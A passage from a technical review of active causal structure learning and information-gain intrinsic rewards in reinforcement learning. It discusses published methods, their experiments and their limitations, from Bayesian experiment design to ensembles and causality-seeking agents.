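The information gained is therefore H(f(G)), the program's present uncertainty about the answer. To compute it, the program groups its current sample of graphs by their value of f(G) and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. It doesn't need to simulate any datasets, and it can reuse the same sample for every candidate intervention.

To form the groups, the program deletes the arrows into the variable it would set, then puts Markov equivalent graphs together. For X in the three-graph example, the chain keeps both arrows. The reverse chain and the fork each lose their arrow into X, which leaves Z → Y and Y → Z. These two are equivalent, so the groups have shares of 1/3 and 2/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. For Y, there are three groups of 1/3 each and the entropy is 1.58 bits. Both entropies match the table.

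Because the shortcut assumes unlimited repetitions, it gives an intervention with faint effects the same score as one with strong effects if both divide the graphs in the same way. Zemplenyi and Miller tested how much this matters in a simulated network of ten on-off variables by varying the number of samples per intervention from 1,000 down to 20. The program learned less accurately with fewer samples, but even with 20 it did significantly better than choosing interventions at random.

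They measured accuracy by the number of arrows the program wrongly included or missed, averaged over 50 simulations. On the ten-variable network, they also tried five ways of grouping the graphs, such as by the variable's direct effects or by everything downstream of it. All five beat random choice and performed about equally well. On the eight-variable network that Murphy had used, with 300 samples per experiment, the method matched random choice after the first intervention and then pulled ahead. Random choice had caught up by the end, because both methods had then set all eight variables once.

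Zemplenyi and Miller showed how much the prior matters by comparing two programs on a chain of eight variables. Both used the same score for interventions, based on the entropies of separate arrows. One started with every graph equally probable. The other, an earlier method by Li and Leong, used the prior based on orderings, which puts less weight on chains. Until the fourth experiment, Li and Leong's method did worse than a program that chose interventions at random.

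### The cell-signaling test

The results on real data were much weaker. Sachs and colleagues measured 11 proteins that help activate human immune cells, and their data have become a standard test for causal discovery. The version that Zemplenyi and Miller used has 1,800 samples without a targeted intervention and 3,600 in which the biologists activated or inhibited one of five proteins. The program started with the observational data and then chose the order in which to receive the data from the five interventions.

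No method did particularly well. The estimated graphs moved further from the benchmark, a network based on biologists' consensus, before they moved closer. Zemplenyi and Miller tried all 120 possible orders of the five interventions, and even the best order made the graph worse at first. With all the data, their method and two competing ones produced the same graph, which had nine arrows that the benchmark lacks.

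They then simulated data from the benchmark network. On these data, their method was within one arrow of the truth, on average, by the fourth experiment. So the method can recover a network of this size and shape when its assumptions hold, but they probably did not hold in the real cells. The biologists' diagram contains a loop, which the candidate graphs do not allow. Some of the drugs also changed a protein's activity rather than its amount, so they did not simply cut the arrows into it. Zemplenyi and Miller add that the final error would probably have been high anyway, because only five of the 11 proteins were manipulated. Studies also disagree about one or two of the benchmark's arrows.

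As with the light that ran on a timer, an entropy score cannot detect that the true system is missing from the candidates.

Zemplenyi and Miller also used data on 14 genes, with 992 observational samples and 13,435 from interventions on eight of the genes. These genes have no agreed network, so they compared each method's estimates with that method's own final graph. Their method approached its final graph significantly faster than random choice did. This shows that the chosen interventions were informative when judged against the method's own final graph, but it is not evidence that the graph was correct.

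The method handles fewer than 20 variables, because its way of sampling graphs becomes too slow beyond that.

### Asking only what the experimenter wants to know

An experimenter often doesn't need the whole graph. A doctor may only want to know whether a drug affects a symptom, so experiments on how the patient's other measurements affect each other would be wasted. *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets the experimenter specify a causal question, then scores each intervention by how much its result is expected to reveal about the answer. The question can be about the whole graph, a single arrow or the size of an effect.

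In the three-graph example, suppose the question is whether Y affects Z. It does in two of the three graphs, so the uncertainty about the answer is 0.92 bits.

| Intervention | Gain about the whole graph | Gain about whether Y affects Z |
|---|---|---|
| Set X | 0.92 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Set Y | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Set Z | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

Setting X and setting Z are equally useful for learning the whole graph, but setting Z is much better for finding out whether Y affects Z. We already know from observation that Y and Z are directly connected. If Y responds when someone sets Z, the arrow runs from Z to Y; otherwise it runs from Y to Z. An experimenter who cannot set Y can therefore still answer the question.

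Toth and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems. In the first tests, which had 20 variables, programs started with 50 observations and received five more samples from each experiment. Programs that chose interventions to learn the graph found it faster than programs that intervened at random or only observed. In the second tests, the goal was to learn how one particular variable affects another. Programs started with five observations, and each experiment added three samples. The version that targeted this effect did significantly better than all the others, and the version that aimed to learn the entire causal model came second. When the programs could not set the variable whose effect was being studied, every version did worse, but the targeted version was clearly ahead from about ten experiments onwards.

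Two details of these tests make the advantage harder to judge. The simulated systems came from the same family of models that the program assumed, so the tests could not show what happens when the assumptions are false, as with the proteins. Also, the random baseline in earlier work often picked a variable at random but always set it to zero. A baseline that also chose the value at random did well in these tests, so some reported advantages over random choice may partly reflect a weak baseline.

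Sometimes the experimenter wants to learn the graph only to decide what to do. In *Causal Entropy Optimization*, Branchini, Dhir and colleagues (2022) give the example of finding the dose of a statin or aspirin that minimizes a patient's level of prostate-specific antigen, when it is unclear how the drugs, cancer and the antigen affect one another. Their program scores each intervention by the information it is expected to provide about both the graph and the best achievable outcome, divided by the intervention's cost. The program found the best intervention faster than an earlier method that assumes a single graph, and it also improved on learning the graph first and then optimizing.

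Rival causal graphs sometimes lead to the same choice of action. Branchini and colleagues show a true graph and a false one that give the same predictions about the effect of an intervention, so an experiment to tell them apart would not help anyone choose. Their score still rewards an intervention for separating such graphs, because it adds information about the graph to information about the outcome. Their approach is a compromise between Lindley's aim of gaining knowledge and the aim of making a good decision.

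### Looking one experiment ahead

The programs by Murphy, by Zemplenyi and Miller, and by Toth and colleagues are all greedy, meaning that they look only one experiment ahead. This works very well in simple cases. For example, suppose seven variables form a line, each directly connected to its neighbors, with no v-structures. Any of the seven could be the root, the variable from which all the arrows lead away, so observation leaves seven possible graphs. Setting the middle variable shows whether it is the root or the root lies to its left or right. At most three graphs remain, and if there are three, setting the middle one of the three remaining variables identifies the correct graph. The greedy rule chooses both of these experiments, which together determine the direction of all six arrows.

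*Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees* (2019) studies tree-structured causal graphs in a setting where the experimenter has unlimited observations but needs to limit interventions. The paper shows that choosing interventions greedily by information gain can require exponentially more of them than necessary, and it proposes an algorithm that uses the structure of the graph instead.

Experiments can be fixed in advance as a batch or chosen one at a time, and He and Geng (2008) gave designs for both. They used an entropy criterion and a minimax criterion, which minimizes the largest set of graphs that could remain. In the line of seven variables, both criteria select the middle variable. Their approach starts from the equivalence class that the observational data seem to support. Zemplenyi and Miller object that this class may be wrong when data are limited, and that later experiments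 will not correct it if they only settle the direction of arrows.

### When the agent has to get to the experiment

In most of this work, the experimenter can pick any variable from a list, and each trial starts afresh. An agent acting in the world usually has fewer options. It may be unable to set some variables, and its actions may matter for reasons other than learning.

Gonzalez-Soto, Feliciano-Avelino and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning*, studied a simulated doctor that can choose between two treatments but cannot set the patient's disease, the reaction to the treatment or whether the patient lives. The doctor holds a separate belief about each possible arrow in the causal graph and updates all of them after every patient. Over 50 patients, a doctor that chose treatments at random learned the arrows best. One that quickly switched to the treatment it thought most effective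 got the best results for its patients but learned less about the causes. The experiment shows a conflict between learning the causes and treating patients well. It doesn't test whether using expected information gain would ease that conflict, because none of the doctors chose treatments for the information they would provide.

Distance can also change which experiment is best. Suppose an agent in the three-graph example can set X where it stands, but must walk three steps to reach Y. It values each bit of information at one unit of reward, discounted by 0.9 per step. If it goes straight to Y, it expects 0.9³ × 1.58, or about 1.16 units. If it sets X first, it gains 0.92 units at once. Two times in three it will then have 1 bit left to learn and walk to Y, which adds 0.44 units on average, for a total of about 1.36. So the agent should start with X, and this would be true even if Y were only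 one step away, whereas an experimenter who could set either variable immediately should start with Y.

The greedy rule also chooses X, but only because X is within reach. If the agent couldn't set any variable from where it stood, the rule would give it no reason to walk anywhere, just as it gave no reason to open the cupboard. An agent that plans further ahead may also have to consider which experiments its actions will make impossible. If setting X locks the door to Y, the agent can expect only 0.92 units from starting with X, so it should walk to Y first.

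## How did information gain become a reward in reinforcement learning?

An agent that has to move to a new place before it can run an experiment needs a way to value the steps that take it there. Reinforcement learning already had a way to do this for ordinary rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, so a reward at the far end of a corridor raises the value of every step towards it. In the 1990s, researchers began to use information gain as the reward.

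Most of the resulting agents track transition probabilities, not causal graphs. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Since the agent sets the action itself, its beliefs about these probabilities are beliefs about the effects of interventions. But these agents treat the state as a whole and don't identify which of its features produced an effect.

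### Paying for changes in the model

*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) describes an early version in which the agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It uses the resulting fractions as its estimated transition probabilities. The agent's reward after each step, D, is the amount by which that step changed these estimates. D can be the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the absolute change in the entropy of the predicted next state, or a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

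A standard method called Q-learning turns these rewards into behavior. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. When action a takes it from s to s′, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

D + γ · max Q(s′, b)

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. Actions that lead towards places where the estimates are still changing acquire high values.

The test world was a row of ten states with ten actions in each. In each of the first nine states, nine actions did nothing and one moved the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a random state. The last state therefore contained nearly everything that takes many observations to learn, but an agent choosing at random needed about ten steps to leave each earlier state. The table gives the total divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, so lower is better.

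| Steps | Random choice | Reward for change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

The rewarded agent started badly because an agent using Q-learning has to come across a reward before it can seek it out. In a larger world, with 100 states and 100 actions, the rewarded agent took 26 million steps to reach nearly complete knowledge, and the random agent took 1.6 billion.

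The agent gets this reward for any change in the entropy of its predicted next state, and it gets as much for a rise as for an equal fall. This entropy measures the agent's uncertainty about the next state, not about how the world works. In the last state, learning raises the entropy, because the agent predicts a single next state with certainty after one try of an action and correctly predicts ten equally likely ones after many tries. Storck and colleagues also set the reward for the first try of any action to zero, because they wanted a bias towards random outcomes, which take more observations to learn. The agent therefore never gets a reward for an action that always has the same result, so it would get nothing for discovering that a reliable lever works a light.

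They studied exploration without a task and left open how to combine it with one. In earlier experiments by Storck, curiosity helped an agent with its task in one environment and slowed it down in another.

### Planning for information

Q-learning finds out where information is by having found some there before. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out what an agent should do if it could plan perfectly. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen so far, and g(a | h) the expected information gain of action a. With τ steps left, the value of the action is

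q_τ(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[max q_τ−1(h′, a′)]

Here h′ is the history after the agent has taken action a and seen the result, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The formula reduces to g when one step is left, but with two or more steps left it gives the agent a reason to open the cupboard.

Sun and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the highest value at every step maximizes the total information the agent can expect to gain over its lifetime. The proof relies on gains adding up on average, but they may not add up in a single run, as in the loose wire example. In Sun and colleagues' example, a learner draws 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of its step-by-step gains rises throughout, while the divergence between its current and starting beliefs rises and falls, because some samples move the beliefs back towards where they started. The sum is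 therefore sound for planning but can badly overstate what the agent has learned.

Planning for information is also much harder than planning for ordinary rewards. A coin has the same value on every plan that reaches it, but the agent learns less from a lever it has already tested. Exact planning therefore requires updating the agent's beliefs along every imagined branch. With four actions, ten possible observations and ten steps to go, there are 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, branches. For worlds with finitely many states, Sun and colleagues proposed approximating the exact plan by solving a series of ordinary planning problems.

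They interpret the discount factor γ to mean that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of having to leave the environment at each step. Without discounting or something similar, the total information gain can be infinite. For a coin of unknown bias, for example, it grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Sun and colleagues construct a world in which increasingly informative slot machines become available so quickly that even the discounted total is infinite.

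### Traveling to where the information is

In *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, Little and Sommer (2013) measured how much an agent loses by having to travel between states, and how much of that loss planning can recover. They compared ordinary agents with one that could jump to any state before each action. Each agent's only task was to learn the transition probabilities of an unfamiliar world, and the study used 200 randomly generated worlds of each of three types.

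The reward was predicted information gain. The agent imagines each possible result of an action, works out how its estimated transition probabilities would change, and averages the divergences between the new and old estimates. This is close to expected information gain but usually smaller, because it counts only improvement in predicting the next result of the same action. For the lever that probably works but has a loose wire, one pull gives an expected 0.27 bits of information about whether the lever works, but only 0.12 bits of predicted information gain, because even an agent that knew the lever worked could not predict every pull.

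A greedy agent chose the action with the highest predicted gain at the next step. A planning agent used value iteration over ten steps. It started with the gain available for each action in each state and worked backwards, adding the best gain available from wherever the action led. The travel cost in the table is the relative difference between the areas under the learning curves of the greedy agent and the agent that could jump.

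| World | How it works | Travel cost | Greedy agent against random choice | Benefit of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Worlds | 10 states; any of 4 actions may lead anywhere | 0.02 | no better | none |
| Mazes | 36 rooms; 4 noisy moves; 30 transporters in the walls, all leading to one room | 2.59 | no better | largest |
| 1-2-3 Worlds | 10 states; 3 actions, with one, two or three equally likely results | 1.27 | better | moderate |

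In Dense Worlds, choosing at random was already close to optimal, so a well-designed reward didn't help. In Mazes, a greedy agent with the right reward did no better than one with no reward, and only planning helped.

*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, the preprint of this work, also tests older methods. An agent that took the action it had tried least often in its current state learned no faster than one that acted at random. An agent that headed for the states it had visited least did worse than random choice in Dense Worlds and 1-2-3 Worlds and better in Mazes, though much worse than planning. Storck and colleagues' method, which combines Q-learning with a reward for model change, at first learned more slowly than random choice, as it had in their own tests.

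Little and Sommer then tested each reward with the other agent's algorithm. Q-learning did no better with predicted information gain as its reward. A reward like Storck's did much better with value iteration, matching the best agent in Mazes, though not in 1-2-3 Worlds. Most of the improvement therefore came from planning rather than from the choice of information measure.

The planning was crude compared with Sun and colleagues'. Value iteration holds the information gains fixed during planning, so a plan can count the same discovery twice. It also relies on the agent's incomplete map, though an agent that planned with the true map did slightly better only in Mazes.

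What the agents learned was useful for later tasks. Little and Sommer stopped them at several points and had them use their knowledge to reach a given state, or to collect rewards for 100 steps. The agent that planned for predicted information gain was the only one that was always among the best. Its starting beliefs matched the way the worlds were generated, which is an advantage a real agent might lack. In Dense Worlds and Mazes, however, agents that had to estimate part of this from their data soon caught up.

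### Every computable world

Little and Sommer's agents knew how many states there were and could see which one they were in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) dropped such assumptions in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent, KL-KSA, considers every environment a computer program could simulate, including those with random outcomes. Its starting probabilities follow Solomonoff's universal prior, which favors environments with short programs. It chooses actions to maximize the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in its name).

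An earlier agent, described in Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), worked only in environments with no randomness. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that this agent could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

KL-KSA ignores static because its formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true environment. Tossing a coin has no expected information gain for the same reason. In a world without randomness, no such uncertainty remains, so an agent can seek observations it cannot predict. On a detuned television, that agent would be rewarded in full for every new picture, while KL-KSA's expected gain is zero once every environment it still believes in assigns the same probabilities to the static.

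Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. This is a strong form of causal knowledge because it includes what would have happened. They also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps, which makes sense because it would have little left to learn inside one. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so KL-KSA serves as an ideal to compare real agents with. Their experiments with it used toy problems.

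### Information in the weights of a network

Counting transitions is hopeless for a robot whose joints can be at any angle, since it will never be in exactly the same state twice. A neural network can generalize from one state to similar ones, but an ordinary network gives a single prediction and no probabilities for rival explanations. *VIME* (2016) got around this with a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The method has three steps:

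1. The network predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each weight has a bell-shaped distribution with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program treats the weights as independent.
2. When new data arrive, the program shifts the means and spreads to fit them. This is variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the exact Bayesian answer among distributions of a convenient shape.
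3. The intrinsic reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weight distribution from the old one.

Because the weights are independent, the divergence is a sum with one term per weight. If a weight's mean moves from μ to μ′ and its spread from σ to σ′, the term is

ln(σ/σ′) + [σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²] / (2σ²) − 1/2

The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Halving the spread of one weight adds 0.46 bits to the reward, and moving its mean by half its spread adds 0.18 bits. Refitting the network after every step would be slow, so the program estimates the change from a single gradient step that accounts for curvature, as *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) describes.

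The reward is thus Bayesian surprise about the weights, which only approximates surprise about the world, because a network's weights can change without changing any prediction. VIME also treats the weights as independent, which they are not. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) shows that replacing VIME's network with one that allowed for dependence between weights made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested, with the rest of the learner unchanged.

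VIME's results were good for 2016. On control tasks with sparse rewards, it did significantly better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions, which rarely reached the goal. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports that, compared with an agent rewarded for visiting rare states, VIME was better at making a simulated cheetah run, about equal on Mountain Car and worse on SwimmerGather.

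### Disagreement between networks

Like any reward based on Bayesian surprise, VIME's is available only after the agent acts, so it can't help the agent compare actions it hasn't tried. Later methods solve this with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately to make the same predictions. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarcer. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) treats each network as a competing hypothesis about the environment and plans actions whose outcomes the networks predict differently.

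With M networks, and p_m standing for network m's probabilities for the next state, the disagreement is

H[average of the p_m] − average of H[p_m]

This is the same mutual information as before, with the networks in place of the explanations. If two of four networks are certain that pulling lever A alone will turn on the light and the other two are certain it will not, the disagreement is 1 bit. If all four give a coin a 1/2 chance of heads, the disagreement is zero.

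An ensemble of M networks is a rough sample of the possible explanations. Its disagreement cannot exceed log₂ M bits, or about 2.3 bits for five networks, however much there is to learn. An even simpler measure is the variance of the networks' predictions, which *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes as an approximation of Bayesian surprise.

Agents that plan with ensembles have since outperformed VIME. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two on a chain of 50 states, where the agent starts near one end and the only large reward is at the other. The planning agents explored more of the chain and collected more reward. But the VIME agent learned only from real experience, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the exploration reward from the effect of planning.

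### Guarantees for a fading bonus

The 2025 paper also provides theory that earlier work lacked. It assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. If the agent's starting beliefs give some probability to functions arbitrarily close to the true one, and the data are sufficient to distinguish the true function from the others, then the information gain from another observation tends to zero as data accumulate. The value of each state with the bonus included then tends to its value in the original task, so in the long run the bonus should no longer distort what the agent does.

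How fast this happens depends on how complicated the world is. For one common kind of model, the paper gives the rate at which the bonus fades after n observations as

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of input variables and α measures how smooth the unknown function is. With α = 2 and two inputs, the exponent is −1/3, so cutting the bonus tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. With eight inputs, the exponent is −1/6 and it takes a million times as much. The rate applies to data collected passively, and an agent that chooses its observations may do better. The guarantee also fails if the starting beliefs exclude the truth, as they did for the agent whose light ran on a timer.

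The paper's algorithm, PTS-BE, works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. At intervals, it uses its current policy and its learned models to imagine several possible futures, each many steps long.
3. It adds expected information gain, computed from the ensemble's disagreement, to the predicted reward at every imagined step.
4. It improves the policy on these imagined futures, and periodically retrains the models on the real data.

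The main test was Mountain Car with random disturbances. In one version the disturbances were equally strong everywhere, and in another they were stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. For comparison, some agents received a bonus for predictive entropy, their total uncertainty about the next state and reward, including the part due to noise. The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task within 1,000 steps.

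| Bonus used by the planning agent | Equal noise | Uneven noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 8 |

With equal noise, an agent that received the information bonus only for real steps, not imagined ones, got the lowest possible score. In a set of mazes, the researchers instead removed the bonus from a planning agent. Planning alone barely helped, so the improvement needed both planning and the bonus. Similarly, in Little and Sommer's mazes, a greedy agent with an information reward did no better than chance.

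On the chain of 50 states, the ensemble did almost as well as Gaussian processes, a more exact method that gives full probability distributions but becomes very slow with large amounts of data. PTS-BE requires extra computation because the agent has to maintain several models and predict many possible futures. That is worthwhile when real steps are hard to obtain, as with a physical robot, but less so when a simulator can supply them easily.

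### Learning the situation or learning the rules

The networks above learn the rules of an environment whose current state the agent can see. Often the state is partly hidden too, and active inference treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, write the expected free energy of a plan as three terms:

G = −(information about hidden states) − (information about model parameters) − (preference for the expected observations)

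The agent favors plans with low G, so either kind of information counts in a plan's favor. The first term equals the agent's uncertainty about its upcoming observations minus the ambiguity defined earlier. The second term, called novelty, is the expected Bayesian surprise about the parameters.

A question belongs to the first term or the second depending on how long its answer stays true. If the two-lever box always has the same wiring, the wiring is a parameter, and an agent that has learned it can rely on it from then on. If someone rewires the box before every trial, the wiring is a hidden state, and the agent has to check it each time.

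Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated both cases with a rat in a T-shaped maze. The safe arm always held a small reward, and the risky arm held a large reward with a probability the rat did not know. When that probability was fixed at 50%, the rat tried the risky arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. When it was 75%, the rat kept to the risky arm. Without the novelty term, a rat that always chose the arm that seemed better could discover the risky arm's advantage only by accident, if the researchers made its choices more random.

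In the other simulation, the probability switched at random between 75% and 25% from trial to trial, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which applied. The rat now visited the cue first on every trial. Learning the risky arm's average success rate would not have helped, because the rat could not tell from the average which probability applied on the current trial.

Active inference has no weight β, but the designer makes a similar choice when setting the preferences. These are on a logarithmic scale, so they can be compared with information in nats. In the first maze, the large reward had a preference of 4 and the small one a preference of 2. The difference of 2 nats counts as much as about 2.9 bits of information. Doubling all the preferences would make the rat less curious, because reward would count for more relative to information.

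*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) also shows the effect of the novelty term. In its simulation, a rat covered an unfamiliar maze almost without retracing its steps. When the researchers removed the term, the rat moved once, to a safe spot, and stayed there.

Hodson and colleagues returned to Sun and colleagues' point that an exact plan must account for what the agent will learn on the way. Their agent updates its beliefs about the model's parameters within every imagined future, whereas the older algorithm updated only its beliefs about hidden states. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to find resources that moved with the seasons. In early trials it survived 8.2% longer on average than the older algorithm and 35% longer than a Bayesian reinforcement learner. It reached its final level of performance 40% faster than the older algorithm, but that level was no higher than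 the older algorithm's.

### A reward for entropy reduction that fades on schedule

Few agents are rewarded directly for reducing the entropy of their beliefs. One is HORIZON, from *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It plays Lux AI Season 3, a competition game in which two fleets of spaceships meet in a series of five matches. Some rules, such as how much a nebula reduces vision, are hidden and change between series but not within one. Teams score points by putting ships on certain tiles near objects called relics, and they can find out which tiles score only by trying them.

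HORIZON maintains a probability distribution over the hidden rules and, for each candidate tile, a probability that the tile scores. The second kind is a simple causal belief, much like "this lever works the light". At each step, the intrinsic reward is

β₁ · (fall in entropy about the rules) + β₂ · (fall in entropy about the tiles, summed)

Both weights decrease in equal steps from the first match to the fifth. They are constant within a match, so the rewards within it telescope, apart from the effect of a slight discount. Across matches, the agent gets more reward for a bit learned early than for the same bit learned late. This suits a series of five, where early knowledge is useful for longer.

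The tile term adds up a separate entropy for each tile, so it can miss real learning, as the sum over arrows did with the note about the levers. If two ships stand on tiles that each have a 1/2 chance of scoring, and the team gains the one point that a single scoring tile gives, the agent learns that exactly one of the two tiles scores but receives no reward. The reward therefore favors testing tiles one at a time.

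Shih and colleagues tested the agent on 500 series with newly drawn rules, then retested it with individual parts removed. In the table, adaptation is the win rate in the fifth match minus the win rate in the first.

| Agent | Matches won | Series won | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON | 72% | 77% | +16 points |
| Without the information reward | 66% | 70% | +8 points |
| Without separate short- and long-term memory | 63% | 66% | +7 points |
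| Recurrent agent with memory across matches | 64% | 67% | +10 points |

Removing the information reward halved the adaptation, as one would expect if the reward leads the agent to investigate early and use the results later. Shih and colleagues did not test a constant weight, so the experiment can't show how much fading the weight contributed. During training, the simulator also supplied the true rules and scoring tiles, and the program adjusted HORIZON's beliefs to match them. An agent in an unfamiliar world would not have these answers. Without them, the entropy of its beliefs could fall because the network had become overconfident, and the agent would collect the same reward.

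## What happened when agents were rewarded for uncertainty about causal links?

HORIZON, the agent for the spaceship game, formed its beliefs with help from the simulator, which supplied the true answers during training. In an unfamiliar world, an agent has to infer causal links from its own experience. A few research groups have built agents that do this and earn an intrinsic reward related to their uncertainty about the links. These agents mostly learned faster or solved more tasks than the agents they were compared with. But the tests are small, and few show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

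### A different causal graph for each context

Zhao and colleagues call their agent the Curious Causality-Seeking Agent. They designed it for worlds in which no single causal graph is right everywhere, like that of the door that opens only when unlocked. The agent works as follows:

1. A neural network summarizes the current state as a list of numbers and matches it to the nearest entry in a codebook, a small set of reference points that the program also learns. Each entry stands for a context, such as "door locked".
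2. A second network, the decoder, turns that entry into a probability for every possible arrow.
3. The agent adds up the entropies of these probabilities to get its intrinsic reward.
4. The agent sets a variable. If taking the intervention into account makes another variable's next value easier to predict, the program raises the probability of an arrow between the two. If it makes the value harder to predict, the program lowers that probability.
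5. The program trains a model to predict each variable from the variables with arrows into it. A penalty on the total of the arrow probabilities favors graphs with few arrows.

The penalty in the last step also affects the reward, because it pushes every probability towards zero. An arrow's probability could fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and its entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, without any evidence against the arrow. With exact Bayesian updating, only data could change the probability.

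The agent does not know how many contexts there are, so the designer has to guess how many entries the codebook needs. If there are too few, two contexts must share an entry, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the shared graph then contains every arrow that exists in either context. They prove that extra entries do not cause this problem, because states from one context spread over several entries with the same graph. In their tests, agents with too few entries predicted much worse than agents with too many.

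Extra entries may still distort the reward. Zhao and colleagues show the graphs their program learned with four entries in a world with two contexts. One entry, which came up 4.5% of the time, had a probability near 0.5 for each of the 45 possible arrows from an earlier object to a later one. At that point, the agent would earn about 45 bits for every step in states matched to this entry, compared with roughly 7 to 17 bits for the other three. The entry does not seem to correspond to a context of its own, so an agent could earn the highest reward for visiting states where there may be nothing new to learn.

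The agent may also be unable to set every variable directly. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two on-off variables, where the agent can set only the first. The system swaps the two values after every step, so the agent can still bring about any combination within two interventions.

### What removing the reward changed

The main test, called Chemical, has ten objects that can each take one of five colors. The agent changes the color of one object, and the change spreads to other objects along the arrows of a causal graph. In the Fork version, the graph is fork-shaped when the first object is red and has every possible arrow otherwise. The Chain version uses a chain instead of the fork. After training, the researchers replaced the values of two, four or six objects with noise and measured how accurately each model predicted what would happen next.

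The best baseline was usually FCDL, an earlier method that also uses a codebook to find a separate graph for each context. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over eight runs.

| Test and number of noisy objects | Full method | Without the reward | Without checking arrows by intervention | FCDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 | 63.2 ± 13.9 | 48.3 ± 8.2 | 58.2 ± 14.5 | 57.8 ± 9.9 |
| Fork, 4 | 50.5 ± 9.9 | 43.5 ± 5.1 | 51.7 ± 8.6 | 49.3 ± 8.9 |
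| Fork, 6 | 50.0 ± 8.6 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 46.0 ± 8.6 | 47.7 ± 6.7 |
| Chain, 2 | 52.0 ± 6.6 | 50.4 ± 8.1 | 47.8 ± 7.5 | 50.7 ± 10.1 |
| Chain, 4 | 49.8 ± 4.1 | 50.6 ± 6.8 | 46.2 ± 5.9 | 48.8 ± 8.9 |
| Chain, 6 | 49.7 ± 5.1 | 48.7 ± 4.4 | 47.9 ± 6.6 | 48.1 ± 5.9 |

The two middle columns come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. The original paper's text describes removing the reward, but its table labels the version that scored 48.3% as lacking "intervention verification". The researchers' slides for the conference version, *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents in Open-ended Worlds* (2025), label the same numbers "wo curiosity-driven exploration" ("wo" means "without"), which matches the paper's text.

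Without the reward, the agent scored about 15 points lower on Fork with two noisy objects, and an average of 8.5 points lower across the three Fork tests. On Chain, it scored an average of 0.6 points lower, though it did slightly better with four noisy objects. The first object's color switches the graph in both Fork and Chain, so it is unclear why the reward helped on Fork but hardly at all on Chain.

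The runs also varied a lot. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 15-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck, although it is the largest of six gaps. The 5-point lead over FCDL in the same test is only 0.9 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck.

On all three Fork tests, the version without the reward did worse than FCDL, which also lacks such a reward. Part of the drop in performance may therefore come from how the rest of the method behaves without the reward. The ablation also doesn't show that the reward has to be about causes, because none of the versions had a different exploration reward, such as one for visiting rare states.

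The learned graphs are more impressive than the accuracy figures. Zhao and colleagues show an example from the context in which all 45 arrows exist. Their agent gave 43 of the arrows a probability above 1/2, and FCDL gave 27 of them a probability that high. In the chain context, their agent found four of the six arrows between neighboring objects, and FCDL found none, but their agent also included two arrows that do not exist.

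Zhao and colleagues then had each model plan actions to change the objects to target colors. Their method earned the highest average reward in all six settings. With two noisy objects, it earned 13.8 on Chain and 14.7 on Fork, while FCDL earned 11.2 and 14.0. Removing the exploration reward had hardly affected accuracy on Chain, so the larger lead there probably comes more from other parts of the method.

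The other environment, Magnetic, has a robot arm, a movable ball and a fixed box. The ball and the box attract each other only if both are red, and their colors change at random between episodes. The method's average reward was 3.19 ± 0.14, compared with 2.85 ± 0.47 for the best competing method. The ablation covers only prediction in Chemical, so it doesn't show whether the exploration reward helped in Magnetic.

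### Learning whether objects interact

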